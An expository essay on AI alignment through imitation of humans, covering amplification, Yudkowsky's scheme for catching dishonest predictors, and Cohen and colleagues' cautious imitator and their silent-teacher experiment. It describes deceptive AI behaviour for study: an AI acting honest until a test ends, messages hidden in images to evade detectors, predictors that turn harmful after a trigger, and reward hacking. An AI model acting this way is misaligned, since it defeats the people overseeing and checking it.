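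The essay *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* proposes a much stronger version. It assumes that for any person there is a machine whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from that person's. The detector can be any combination of people and computers that uses at most 10³⁰ basic operations. The comparison covers many copies over about a year, including copies that start out sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk.

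The essay then describes replacing everyone in the world with their machine copy, one at a time, starting with people such as the US president. If any replacement noticeably changed the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the copy from the person. By assumption no such detector exists, so a world run by the copies would turn out as well or badly as one run by people. This counts as alignment in the essay's sense, because humanity would be no worse off than without AI.

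This proof has two gaps. First, the rest of the world is too large to count as a detector. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common rough estimate, eight billion people perform some 250 times the permitted total in a year. The essay suggests that a smaller detector around each person would probably work as well, but does not prove it. Second, small changes could add up. If each replacement raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten billion, no realistic experiment would detect it, but eight billion replacements could raise the chance by as much as 80 percentage points.

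Readers mostly objected on other grounds. One argued that an AI smarter than its testers would realise it was being tested, behave like the human until the test ended, and then pursue its own aims. The essay's author replied that such an AI would not have passed, because the strong test requires it to act like the human in all circumstances, including when nobody is watching. The author regards the test as a mathematical criterion, like a building's centre of mass, not a procedure anyone has to carry out.

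The critic answered that the point of a test is to run it before it matters. He compared this to a bank testing applicants for a teller job. The test may be informative if the bank advertised only at a local college, but it is almost irrelevant if the bank also advertised on a private forum for brilliant con artists, because they will behave like honest applicants until they have access to the money.

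An imitator can fail the strong criterion and still pass the developers' test, for example by sending an outsider encrypted messages in cat pictures. Some possible detector has the outsider's private key built in and could easily read the messages, so the imitator fails the criterion. But the developers do not have the key, so the imitator may pass every detector they can build.

The strong criterion is close to exact imitation and offers much of the same protection, but its definition gives developers no way to check whether they have met it. Passing a real Turing test is evidence about the situations and harms that the judges could examine. That evidence is more convincing if there was little reason to expect the AI to be deceptive, which depends on the training process that produced it.

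## Making the human easier to imitate

Developers can make the human (H) easier to imitate by changing H's behaviour, which measures of distance treat as fixed. They can ask H to work in a way that a machine could follow, limit H to a day's work, or show H only very small questions. If H's behaviour becomes simple enough, a model might match it without superhuman abilities.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

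Christiano called one such method "meeting halfway" and described it on Arbital as a game with three players. Hugh is a human overseer, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced a piece of work. Hugh must complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will attribute to Arthur. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is for, and training rewards it only when Eva attributes its work to Hugh. The game is a GAN in which the person who supplies the examples cooperates with the imitator.

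Suppose the task is to write a clear explanation of how vaccines work. One round goes like this:

1. Arthur writes an explanation, and the developers hold it back.
2. Hugh and Eva study the request without seeing Arthur's text. Hugh can question Eva to find out what it would treat as a sign of human writing.
3. Hugh writes his own explanation. If Eva has learned that Arthur never uses analogies, he explains vaccines without any.
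4. Eva receives both texts and guesses which is which. A correct guess gives Eva 1 point and Arthur −1, and a wrong guess does the reverse.

Hugh's time is expensive, so developers would usually use Arthur's output directly and hold a round only occasionally, either at random or when another system flagged a possible mistake. Arthur would still choose every output as though a round were about to follow.

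Christiano gives a video-game example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Hugh sometimes collects a star. Arthur cannot learn to do this, but could score just as many points in other ways. Eva learns that any player who collects a star is human. In ordinary imitation training, Arthur might chase stars it cannot catch and finish with very few points. In the three-player game, Hugh notices Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, while still scoring as highly as he can. Eva has to look for another difference, and Hugh tries to remove that one too.

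Eva has to remember Arthur's earlier strategies as well as its latest one. Otherwise Arthur could switch back to a strategy that Eva had stopped looking for, and the two could keep cycling through the same strategies.

Christiano thought the game was unlikely to produce a carefully planned catastrophe, because Arthur and Eva are trained only to do well at guessing and being guessed. Hugh does all the planning about how to complete the task. If Eva can recognise a disastrous action, it will attribute it to Arthur, since Hugh would hardly ever take one. Training therefore discourages Arthur from disastrous actions, and the operators can also reject any output that Eva attributes to Arthur.

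Meeting halfway could recover much of the guarantee that an exact copy offers. If even an ideal Eva cannot tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur gives each output with the same probability as Hugh does when he adapts to Arthur, and Hugh is still a trusted person. Arthur does not need all of Hugh's abilities. In Yudkowsky's Go example, the program would no longer have to reproduce all of Shusaku's style, because Shusaku would give up the parts it could not copy. A real Eva would still miss an encrypted message in a cat picture, so the guarantee covers only the differences she can find.

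### Walking and crawling

The game can get stuck with Arthur never learning to do the task. Hugh always does it, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell the two players apart. Eva attributes each successful way of doing the task to either Hugh or Arthur. Arthur cannot find a successful method that Eva attributes to Hugh, and Hugh cannot find one that Eva attributes to Arthur.

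Christiano used this to define the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. The intersection can do a task, relative to a particular Eva, if Eva cannot learn any rule that divides the successful methods in this way. Roughly, this means both players must be able to succeed using methods that Eva cannot tell apart.

The intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities can be much weaker than either player's own abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but Eva can always tell them apart, and they share no way of moving.

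Hugh now has to imitate too, and Yudkowsky's calculator example suggests this could be hard. Christiano proposed giving Hugh AI tools. In the video game, Hugh could control an assistant with instructions such as "move to point X", so that its movements look like a machine's. A program could also make small changes to a recording of Hugh's play until the recording fooled Eva. The second method gives less protection, because the program chooses part of what Arthur learns to copy.

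Hugh must also understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. If Eva's rule is a short list of features with a weight for each, he can read it. If Eva is a large neural network, he needs explanations of its guesses or a lot of trial and error. Christiano also took experience with GANs to suggest that Eva and Arthur must have roughly equal abilities for training to work.

If this works, Arthur reaches only the level of the intersection. Developers would then need something like amplification to reach the rest of Arthur's abilities, and Christiano was less certain how often that would work here than in his other proposals.

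He also thought that researchers already met their systems halfway, without calling it that, by choosing tasks that existing systems can do and demonstrating them in ways the systems can copy. He agreed that imitating a person is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means, but did not expect this problem to get radically worse as AI improved. He gave little argument for this, and Yudkowsky's case depends on the opposite expectation.

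### One day of thought

A time limit excludes anything a person could do only with more time. Christiano limited his workers to one day because training examples were scarce, but short tasks may also be easier to copy because mistakes have less time to compound. A small mistake can put an imitator in a situation the human never reached, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger mistake.

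*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, where an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the expert's own examples, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the system being controlled is very stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. If the error grew by 10% at each step, it would be about 117 times larger after 50 steps and nearly 14,000 times larger after 100. Office workers who send each other messages are a very different case, so the theorem does not tell us how much a one-day limit would help.

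Yudkowsky thought that imitating even one day of work by someone with an IQ of 90 was far too much to ask. He worried that developers would have to lower the standard a long way before imitation stopped being enormously demanding, and that the target might then not be very intelligent, human, or known to be trustworthy.

Limiting workers to one day shortens the behavior the imitator has to reproduce, but doesn't narrow it much. The day's questions could draw on anything a worker has learned in their life, so the imitator still needs most of a person's knowledge and common sense.

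Yudkowsky also thought that such workers might achieve too little together. He was not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. He found a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano much more promising, but the time limit rules it out.

He illustrated the worry with a Go-playing network whose moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, then run the first one from there, and repeat. The moves would stop improving when they reached the first network's ceiling, because the loop would receive no outside information about how to play better. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because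 he expected people, even with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers.

Shortening the workday makes the worker easier to copy, but it also makes the bureaucracy less likely to succeed. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky named a length that would clearly solve both problems.

### Questions small enough to copy exactly

Another way to reduce what the model must imitate is to limit what the worker sees. In a 2019 discussion of a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, a commenter explained that Christiano no longer wanted to imitate people broadly, including their planning. The commenter understood the new aim to be imitating a small part of human behaviour, which a model could hopefully learn exactly.

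The commenter based this on a more cautious statement by Christiano, who was "relatively optimistic" that a model could learn enough from people to stay both general and aligned on every kind of input. Christiano thought this would probably work if people could consistently break questions into simpler pieces until only very simple ones were left.

H is easier to imitate when the questions are small. In an extreme case, each worker sees only 16 bits, about two typed characters. There are 65,536 possible inputs, so developers could ask H about all of them several times and store the most common answers in a table. No input would be unfamiliar to the imitator. The table would usually leave out H's rare lapses, which an exact copy would reproduce, and it would not have to represent H's brain. If a question instead consists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰ possible questions,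 and a model would have to work out H's answers to nearly all of them from the tiny number that H had answered.

Very short messages also leave little room for a persuasive but harmful argument. Christiano hoped that a suitable combination of workers would be harder to manipulate than any one of them, and called this security amplification. He warned that it would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human. Training could introduce others, and the model might not be able to learn a fully secure way of behaving.

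Mathematically, 16 bits are general enough. A computer carries out any program as a long series of tiny operations, and people could do the same by following a rule for each small input. But Yudkowsky complained about this arrangement, in which good people operate a machine they do not understand. H's judgement about a transit system cannot affect the answer to a two-character question. Someone who discussed the idea with Christiano pointed out that dividing a task so finely is much like programming, and that people make mistakes when they write programs. Safety would then depend mostly on the instructions and very little on H's character.

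Christiano's scheme therefore needs questions between these extremes, simple enough for a model to learn H's answers reliably but complex enough for H's judgement to matter. "Would this message embarrass the person who receives it?" might work if the message is short. Christiano was optimistic about such questions because he hoped people could break problems down far enough, but the 2018 experiment did not test whether they can.

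### Why the target grows again

Even if A[1] copies H exactly on small questions, A[2] has to copy the larger system that trains it. That system takes a whole question, divides it among the workers and combines their replies. A[2] gets the same whole question but has to find a shortcut to the answer, and there are far too many possible questions for anyone to check the shortcut on each one.

The 2019 commenter added in a correction that the problems small questions might solve at the start would return in later rounds, where the commenter understood Christiano to be relying on informed oversight. Narrow inputs could therefore give the scheme the trustworthy first model that Yudkowsky thought it lacked, but they would not make later models trustworthy.

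Christiano was mostly thinking of these later rounds when he wrote *Against mimicry*. In these rounds, the new model will almost certainly fall short of its target somewhere. Meeting halfway could help here too, with the amplified system taking Hugh's place and keeping its answers within the new model's reach. For example, if A[5] cannot follow an argument that combines forty cost estimates, the system around A[4] could look for one that needs only five. But a round makes progress only if the intersection of the amplified system and A[5] is more capable than A[4], so amplification stalls if the system has to simplify too much.

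Christiano mentioned two ways to stop a reward-trained model from exploiting weaknesses in its overseer: meeting halfway, and keeping the model close to an attempted imitation by limiting the KL divergence between them. He called these solutions tricky but possibly helpful, and was more concerned that developers would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. Searching many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good method, and he thought a competitive system would have to be able to use it. Amplification also strengthens the search people already do when they plan.

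The person he was talking to thought an overseer could search more safely than a training process. An overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many options to consider and which kinds to avoid, whereas designers have to fix the limits on a training process in advance and apply them everywhere. This is a good reason to prefer imitation for the training step, but it assumes the new model can copy the overseer's caution along with its search.

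### Learning over weeks

A worker who lives for one day cannot spend a month learning a subject. In 2025, an exchange began about whether imitation could capture that kind of learning at all. Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, had proposed a relative of iterated amplification called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, in which a human takes advice from a slightly more intelligent AI under strict rules about which advice is safe to accept. For instance, the rules might allow the advisor only to prove or disprove statements that the human has chosen, with a computer checking each proof. Developers record what the human does with this help, train a successor to imitate that behavior, and put the successor in the human's place. The extra intelligence comes from separately trained advisors rather than from copies of the current model, as in iterated amplification.

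Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person but not how they figure things out over weeks and months, so the first successor would be far less capable than the human it replaced. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too.

Byrnes suggested a test using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Developers would train it from scratch to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. They would show another network the full record of its improvement. Byrnes thought that the second network, with its weights frozen, could not continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human, and Wyeth agreed. Wyeth later said that future imitators might manage it if they had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would. Byrnes doubted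 this, and thought that learning chess in this way and learning a new science were the same kind of problem.

Gwern, a writer on AI, suggested that a language model could write out Go positions with its estimate of each move's value, look a few moves ahead, and train on its own improved estimates. Byrnes did not dispute that this might work, but such a model would no longer be purely an imitator. He compared it to a Pac-Man player that first learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, then trains to increase its score and soon stops being kind. If imitation is what makes a system safe, developers cannot add a different kind of learning and assume the result is still safe.

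Wyeth wanted to avoid this by using imitation to learn how the person learns. Developers would start with a powerful general method of continual learning and adjust it until it matched a particular human. Byrnes asked why developers who could do that would need the rest of the plan, since they could run a million copies of the person at a hundred times normal speed. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, because nobody has lived that long and it is unclear what a faithful copy would do. He thought shorter runs would be powerful but would sacrifice too much capability compared with easier kinds of AI. He has since come to doubt that his proposal is workable, partly because it is hard to limit how much computation an advisor has already absorbed in training.

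Byrnes set out his argument more fully in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose Joe spends a month learning introductory category theory. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today and as he will be after the month, but not the process that turns one into the other, at least not well enough to imitate somebody who spends years building a new field. Joe's learning changes his brain, but the imitator's weights stop changing when its training ends. It would have to reproduce the effects of millions of learning steps using only the network's temporary activity.

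One reply was that the model could write notes to itself. Byrnes thought this would fail, and gave the example of a model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra. Developers give it several textbooks on the subject and ask it to go beyond them. Each idea in the books depends on earlier ones, and the network has only a limited number of layers to work through them before it produces the next token. A commenter pointed out that the model can write down a conclusion and then read it, which allows longer chains of reasoning. Byrnes answered that the notes only add to the text the model would have to make sense of afresh for every token. The commenter still thought that training on reward might teach a model to write notes it could easily use. According to Byrnes, nobody had tried the experiment.

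Another commenter thought Byrnes had found a limit of transformers, the type of network most language models use, rather than a limit of imitation. A transformer with frozen weights has the same number of layers regardless of its training. On this view, a network that carries a richer memory from one step to the next might learn to imitate long-term learning.

Some experiments appear to show an imitator learning how to learn. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues used a method called algorithm distillation, which trains transformers on records of other AI systems improving at a task. Byrnes was sceptical of this work and of later studies like it. He compared such an imitator to someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then wins in two by using the friend's final strategy. The watcher has learned how to win that fight, which is different from learning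 how to learn. A better test would end the records while the original system was still improving, then check whether the imitator improved beyond anything in them. A commenter thought one of the later studies had shown this, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes questioned how to read its graph.

One-day workers face a similar difficulty. A worker who knows only arithmetic in the morning must understand yesterday's notes on calculus before using them, and that may take longer than a day. Iterated amplification has one advantage over a single frozen model: every distillation changes the weights, so A[5] could start with ideas that the workers around A[4] had to develop slowly. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because he does not expect a closed system of language models to invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. When a commenter mentioned a recent system that seemed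 to make progress in mathematics as people do, he replied that it had relied on Lean, a proof-checking program, to determine which proofs were correct. There is no such program for checking which of two transit designs is better.

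## Checking an untrusted imitator against real people

No program can determine which of two transit designs is better, but developers can check an imitator of H by giving H the same question. But H only has time to answer a tiny fraction of the questions that an amplified system answers, and a dishonest imitator might cheat only on the rest.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the 2018 exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky recalled an earlier conversation with Christiano and described a way to use H's time efficiently. In this scheme, developers train a million powerful predictors of H, varied enough that at least one will have the simple goal of predicting faithfully. The developers don't know which one, so they look for questions on which the predictions differ and ask a real person those questions. They trust predictors less if they gave the person's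 answer a low probability, and eventually discard them. A dishonest predictor may behave perfectly for years, but when it first makes a bad prediction, it disagrees with the honest one. The developers can then pause the system and ask a person.

One obvious drawback is the computation needed to run a million predictors instead of one. Yudkowsky wanted the slowdown to be closer to twentyfold, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Christiano said he had offered the ensemble only as one possible approach when Yudkowsky asked how anybody could solve the problem. He had hoped that developers could represent a large ensemble implicitly, without running each predictor separately. By 2018 he was pessimistic about that and had more hope for verification and transparency.

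### Fourteen million days of work

Yudkowsky also calculated how many human answers the scheme would need. Suppose the amplified system sends 10¹⁵ messages. A dishonest predictor chooses a billion of them and, for each one, assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ to a harmful message that H would never send. About a thousand harmful messages then get through, and Yudkowsky supposed that an attack like this could corrupt the system's output.

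A predictor's probabilities have to add up to 1, so the dishonest predictor must take its 10⁻⁶ from the messages H might really send. If an honest predictor gives H's actual message a probability of p, the dishonest one gives it 0.999999p. Each human answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the dishonest predictor by 0.999999. After n answers, the odds have changed by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

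A million answers reduce the odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Seven million reduce them by a factor of about 1,100, which is roughly the 1,000-to-1 level Yudkowsky wanted.

He then doubled the number of answers to allow for luck. Suppose the predictors gamble on details of H's answers that nobody can foresee. For example, when H could use either of two equally good words, each predictor treats one of them as almost certain. After ten gambles, about a thousand of the million predictors have won every time, and each has gained roughly 1000 to 1 over an honest predictor that gave each word a probability of one half. Cancelling this lead takes another seven million answers, for a total of 14 million. One predictor in the million might win twenty times in a row, which would bring the total to about 21 million.

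Each answer takes a person a day, so 14 million answers would take about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected that the developers would need 14 million answers for every bad predictor. If there were a million bad predictors, everyone alive would have to work for nearly five years. Christiano said that needing a million people would not rule the scheme out. Yudkowsky thought that finding even 100 people trustworthy enough to take part was already a lot to ask.

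These figures assume that the developers can find the corrupted messages. On every other message, the two predictors agree, so H's answer gives no evidence about which is honest. Only one message in a million is corrupted, so developers choosing messages at random would need about seven trillion answers to reach 1000 to 1. Yudkowsky did not see how to find the disagreements, because each predictor would have to list its probability for every message that H could send, but he thought he might be missing a mathematical trick.

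Developers could avoid the list by having one predictor write several million answers to a question and computing how likely each answer is under the others. A dishonest predictor would write the harmful message about once in a million attempts, and an honest one would give that message almost no probability. This uses computing power instead of people's time. But it does not prove which predictor is dishonest, because if the developers ask H the question, H's ordinary answer is almost equally likely under both predictors.

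### Can one answer expose a bad predictor?

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the scheme would need only "O(1) samples per bad predictor", a fixed number that does not grow with the size of the system. He considered this mathematical problem tricky but not frightening.

*Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a simple case. A predictor gives equal weight to an accurate model of the situation and an adversarial hypothesis that differs from the model in only a few strategically chosen situations. Once a person gives feedback on one of those situations, the predictor can rule out the adversarial hypothesis.

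One answer is enough here because the bad hypothesis confidently predicts the wrong one. If it had given the harmful message a probability of one half, each human answer would only halve its odds, and ten answers would bring them to about 1000 to 1 against it. Yudkowsky's predictor is hard to expose because it produces a harmful message with a probability of only 10⁻⁶, but the system is large enough that this still results in a thousand harmful messages.

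Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* poses a more general version, which a later proposal attributes to Christiano. A system answers 100,000 questions a day, and a person has time to answer one of them. The day goes badly unless all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. The system learns from the person's answers, and over any series of questions its total log loss is at most 10 bits higher than that of a model whose predictions are always acceptable. On a bad day, its expected loss across all questions is at least one bit higher than that model's. If the person answers a question chosen at random, the expected extra loss on that question can be as low as 1/100,000 of a bit, so the system can have a million bad days before its extra loss reaches 10 bits.

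The developers can do much better if the system keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and gives good ones at least a thousandth of the total weight. Each day they ask a human the question on which the hypotheses disagree most, which limits bad days to 1,000. Arbital suggests that no method can do better in the worst case, where about a thousand models are equally likely and each makes one strange prediction of its own. Each human answer then eliminates one model, which is the rate Christiano hoped for.

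A neural network does not come with a list of hypotheses. Developers could use the network to look for questions that it will answer badly, but a bad score might only mean that H is unpredictable. They need to know how much worse the network does than a good model would, but they have no good model for comparison.

Amplification also makes the search larger. In Arbital's example, a person wants to estimate how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits. The person asks how many begin with 10 and how many with 11, and the system divides each of these questions in the same way. There are more than 10³⁰ possible subquestions, and a bad answer to just one, such as an absurdly high number for primes beginning with 100100, could pass up through the tree and spoil the final answer. Arbital leaves this problem open and concedes that the whole approach faces a real challenge if no solution is possible.

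Looking for disagreements can be dangerous because a dishonest predictor might deliberately disagree about a strange question so that the developers show H something that harms or manipulates H. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* proposes asking H only about questions that come up in the system's normal work, and only when predictors with good records disagree. This prevents a dishonest predictor from writing the question itself, although it can still wait for a convenient one. However, the predictors may disagree when the system cannot wait for a person to answer. To reduce this risk, developers could search in advance for questions likely to come up, as long as the search tries few possibilities and never looks inside the predictors. The proposal aims to have the number of questions to H grow roughly in proportion to the number of predictors, but does not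 prove that this is possible.

All these methods need at least one predictor that imitates H well. Yudkowsky saw no obvious way to make the scheme work with imperfect imitators. Christiano thought finding one was another tricky mathematical problem, probably either impossible or far easier than most of alignment.

This reply leaves a serious gap, because Christiano's own approach relies on imitators that make many mistakes. Yudkowsky's dishonest predictor loses only a millionth of a nat per answer compared with a perfect one. An honest but clumsy predictor might easily lose a hundredth of a nat, ten thousand times as much. If developers keep whichever predictor best matches H's answers, they will discard the honest one.

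### Small error rates in a large system

A[20] stands in for a little over a million workers. If each worker has an independent one-in-a-million chance of making a disastrous error, the chance of at least one error in a million calls is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Suppose developers want to show by testing that the error rate is below one in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the probability that n random tests all come out clean would be about e^(−n/1,000,000). This falls to 5% at about three million tests, so the developers need that many clean results to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. After a single failure, they would have to start again or accept a higher rate.

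The same calculation applies at any scale. If a system makes N calls, ruling out an error rate of one in N takes about 3N tests without an error. People would have to check about three answers for every call, and in that time they could have done all the work themselves. Random testing can therefore show that an imitator is usually reliable, but not that a very large system will run without a disaster. To show that, developers need to know where to look for errors, or need a design that prevents some errors without testing for them.

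Errors can also build up over a long task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an earlier result for an imitator that makes mistakes at a rate of ε in situations the human would reach. Because mistakes compound, the guaranteed limit on errors over T steps is T²ε. If ε is one in a million and the task has 1,000 steps, that limit is 1, but it would be 0.001 if mistakes did not lead to others. A better training method can reduce the limit to Tε if the imitator can more or less recover from its mistakes.

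These guarantees apply to tasks that restart, such as driving practice in which the learner gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for work that never restarts. Their example is a software company's sales representative, who can't begin again with a client after a bad email.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person and a weight for how plausible each one is. Whenever the person chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The developers choose α, which is a small number. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious because it keeps more models.

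As before, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the person what to do.

Developers using this rule would not have to prove which of Yudkowsky's predictors is dishonest. The honest predictor gives the harmful message a probability of zero, so the imitator never sends it, but asks H one time in a million. Over a billion messages, the attack would produce about a thousand questions for H instead of a thousand harmful messages.

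The imitator can also follow the rule without listing every possible message. It can have one of its models write an answer, then compare the probabilities that all the models assign to that answer. If the model that wrote the answer assigned it 10% and the lowest probability from any model is 4%, the imitator uses the answer with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise asks H. The imitator then uses each answer exactly as often as the rule requires.

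The protection depends on whether the imitator keeps the true model of the person. If it does, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action cannot be higher than the person's own. Counting the cases in which the person answers, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the person acting alone. A limit of this kind, with k = 1 + θ, would keep most of an exact copy's protection. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps the true model forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's starting weight. If α is a thousandth of w, this bound is 99.9%.

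They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often: the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking at each step has a finite expected value. The imitator may still ask infinitely many questions. For example, the probability could fall as 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps. The imitator would then ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and its questions would become very rare but never stop.

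In the simulated travel agency, each of three clients wants some mix of four restaurant features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and a client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 531,441 possible models of the employee who chooses the features. After 1,000 steps in one run, the best-supported model gave one combination of features a probability of 2/9, while the models on the imitator's list gave it probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9. The imitator used the lowest, 1/9. Over 32,768 steps, it queried the employee about 487 times on average. Three steps in eight involve a request from a client, so it queried the employee on roughly 4% of requests.

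The simulation went far better than the theorems guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰, even though the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The theorem that unlikely events stay unlikely is also loose. Over 1,000 steps at the travel agency, it gives no useful limit unless the event's probability with the employee in charge has more than two quintillion zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. This is partly because the factors of 1 + θ multiply from step to step. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the limits depend badly on α and w, and do not know whether anyone can improve them.

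The assumptions are also demanding. The developers have to choose α without knowing w, and a person has to be available whenever the imitator asks. The outside world must respond to an action the same way whether the person or the imitator took it. The hardest assumption to meet is realizability, the condition that made Yudkowsky think an exact imitator of H would have to be superintelligent. If no model on the list is accurate, all might share the same mistake, and the imitator would act on it without asking. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a good enough approximation of the person might be sufficient, but do not prove it.

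The proof still answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because it describes a way to use a set of predictors, most of them untrustworthy, without first identifying the honest one. Michael Cohen presented it in a post ambitiously titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. One commenter read the method as an attempt to take all the creativity out of an AI's thinking. This seems fair, because if even one plausible model of H rules out a useful idea, the AI can't produce it without H's help.

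### Staying close to an imitation of a human

Christiano had considered training a model on reward while keeping it close to an attempted imitation of a person. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that this can fail even if the imitation learns as well as possible. Their imitator considers every program that could describe the person's behaviour and halves a program's starting weight for each additional bit of length. No real computer could run it, but it is a standard mathematical model of careful, open-minded prediction.

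For any program that predicts H well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until a particular event first happens, such as a flood in the warehouse. After that, it predicts that H will do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. The second program is only slightly longer, because it adds only descriptions of the event, the reward and the target reward level, plus a short search procedure. If these additions take Δ bits, the second program's starting weight is 2^−Δ times that of the first.

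Until the flood, both programs make identical predictions, so observing H cannot change their relative weight. When the flood comes, the imitator still assigns a probability of about 2^−Δ to H suddenly starting to pursue reward regardless of the consequences. If Δ were 20, a reward-trained agent could exploit this by switching to that behaviour, which would add about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its total KL divergence from the imitator. The switch would add this amount only once, however long the behaviour continued. If developers allowed the agent 0.01 nats per word, the total allowed would reach 14 nats after 1,400 words.

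The second program is like the patient dishonest predictor in Yudkowsky's scheme. A human answer after the flood would be strong evidence against that program, but an imitator that no longer learns from H never gets that answer.

More training data hardly helps. It rules out simple events that have already happened as the trigger, but new simple events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

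The result matters most when developers combine imitation with reward. A model that only imitates would switch to the harmful behaviour about once in 2^Δ opportunities, whereas a reward-trained agent searches for the switch. Ordinary imitation training still leaves the switch possible. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves an upper bound on KL(expert‖imitator) that grows with the task's length and shrinks with more demonstrations. A small KL divergence in that direction still allows an imitator to give some probability to acts that the expert would never perform.

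### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. A second program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on that score. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats.

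The agents learned to say nothing, because when the teacher was silent, the student often gave an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. An agent with 20 nats used much of its allowance early to establish the silence, and then needed very little to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit. An agent with 10 nats did not have enough to change the spacing. It used almost all its allowance to establish the silence, with only moderate success.

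If a behaviour is 10 nats from the original model, that model would produce it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that a real teacher would repeatedly ignore remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 conversations. They concluded that the agent was probably further from the people behind Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral itself. This is a guess, since they did not measure how common such conversations are in the data. Web text also includes blank forms and broken pages, which may make silence more common there than it is among real teachers.

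Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

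This experiment supports the claim that a reward-trained agent can turn a small allowance into a lasting change in behaviour, as long as the new behaviour is simple. It does not show an agent taking control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak for that. They also note that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward, so the experiment does not test their claim that the most rewarding behaviours tend to be simple.

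### Would a more cautious imitator be enough?

Their solution is to keep the agent close to the imitator that asks for help. If that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than H does, then

KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖H).

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of H. If H would never do something, the imitator assigns it zero probability, so the agent cannot do it under any finite limit on nats. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

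Sometimes no action will be close enough to the imitator, so the agent has to stop or ask H. Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this for large models. Training several networks and comparing their predictions might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same examples could easily miss the same possibility.

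They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. In an online discussion of this approach, one commenter thought it would work only until people wanted an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that developers who can extend a reward to a new situation can probably extend their idea of normal behaviour to it too. The first commenter disagreed, because people can recognise that someone has won a chess game or cured malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps. There may be many good but abnormal ways to reach normal goals.

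Amplification is a possible answer, because H working with many copies of A[n] might think of steps that H alone would not. But the cautious imitator would then need an accurate model of that whole system among its hypotheses, and it would have to put each of its questions to the system, which is much slower and more expensive to consult than one person.

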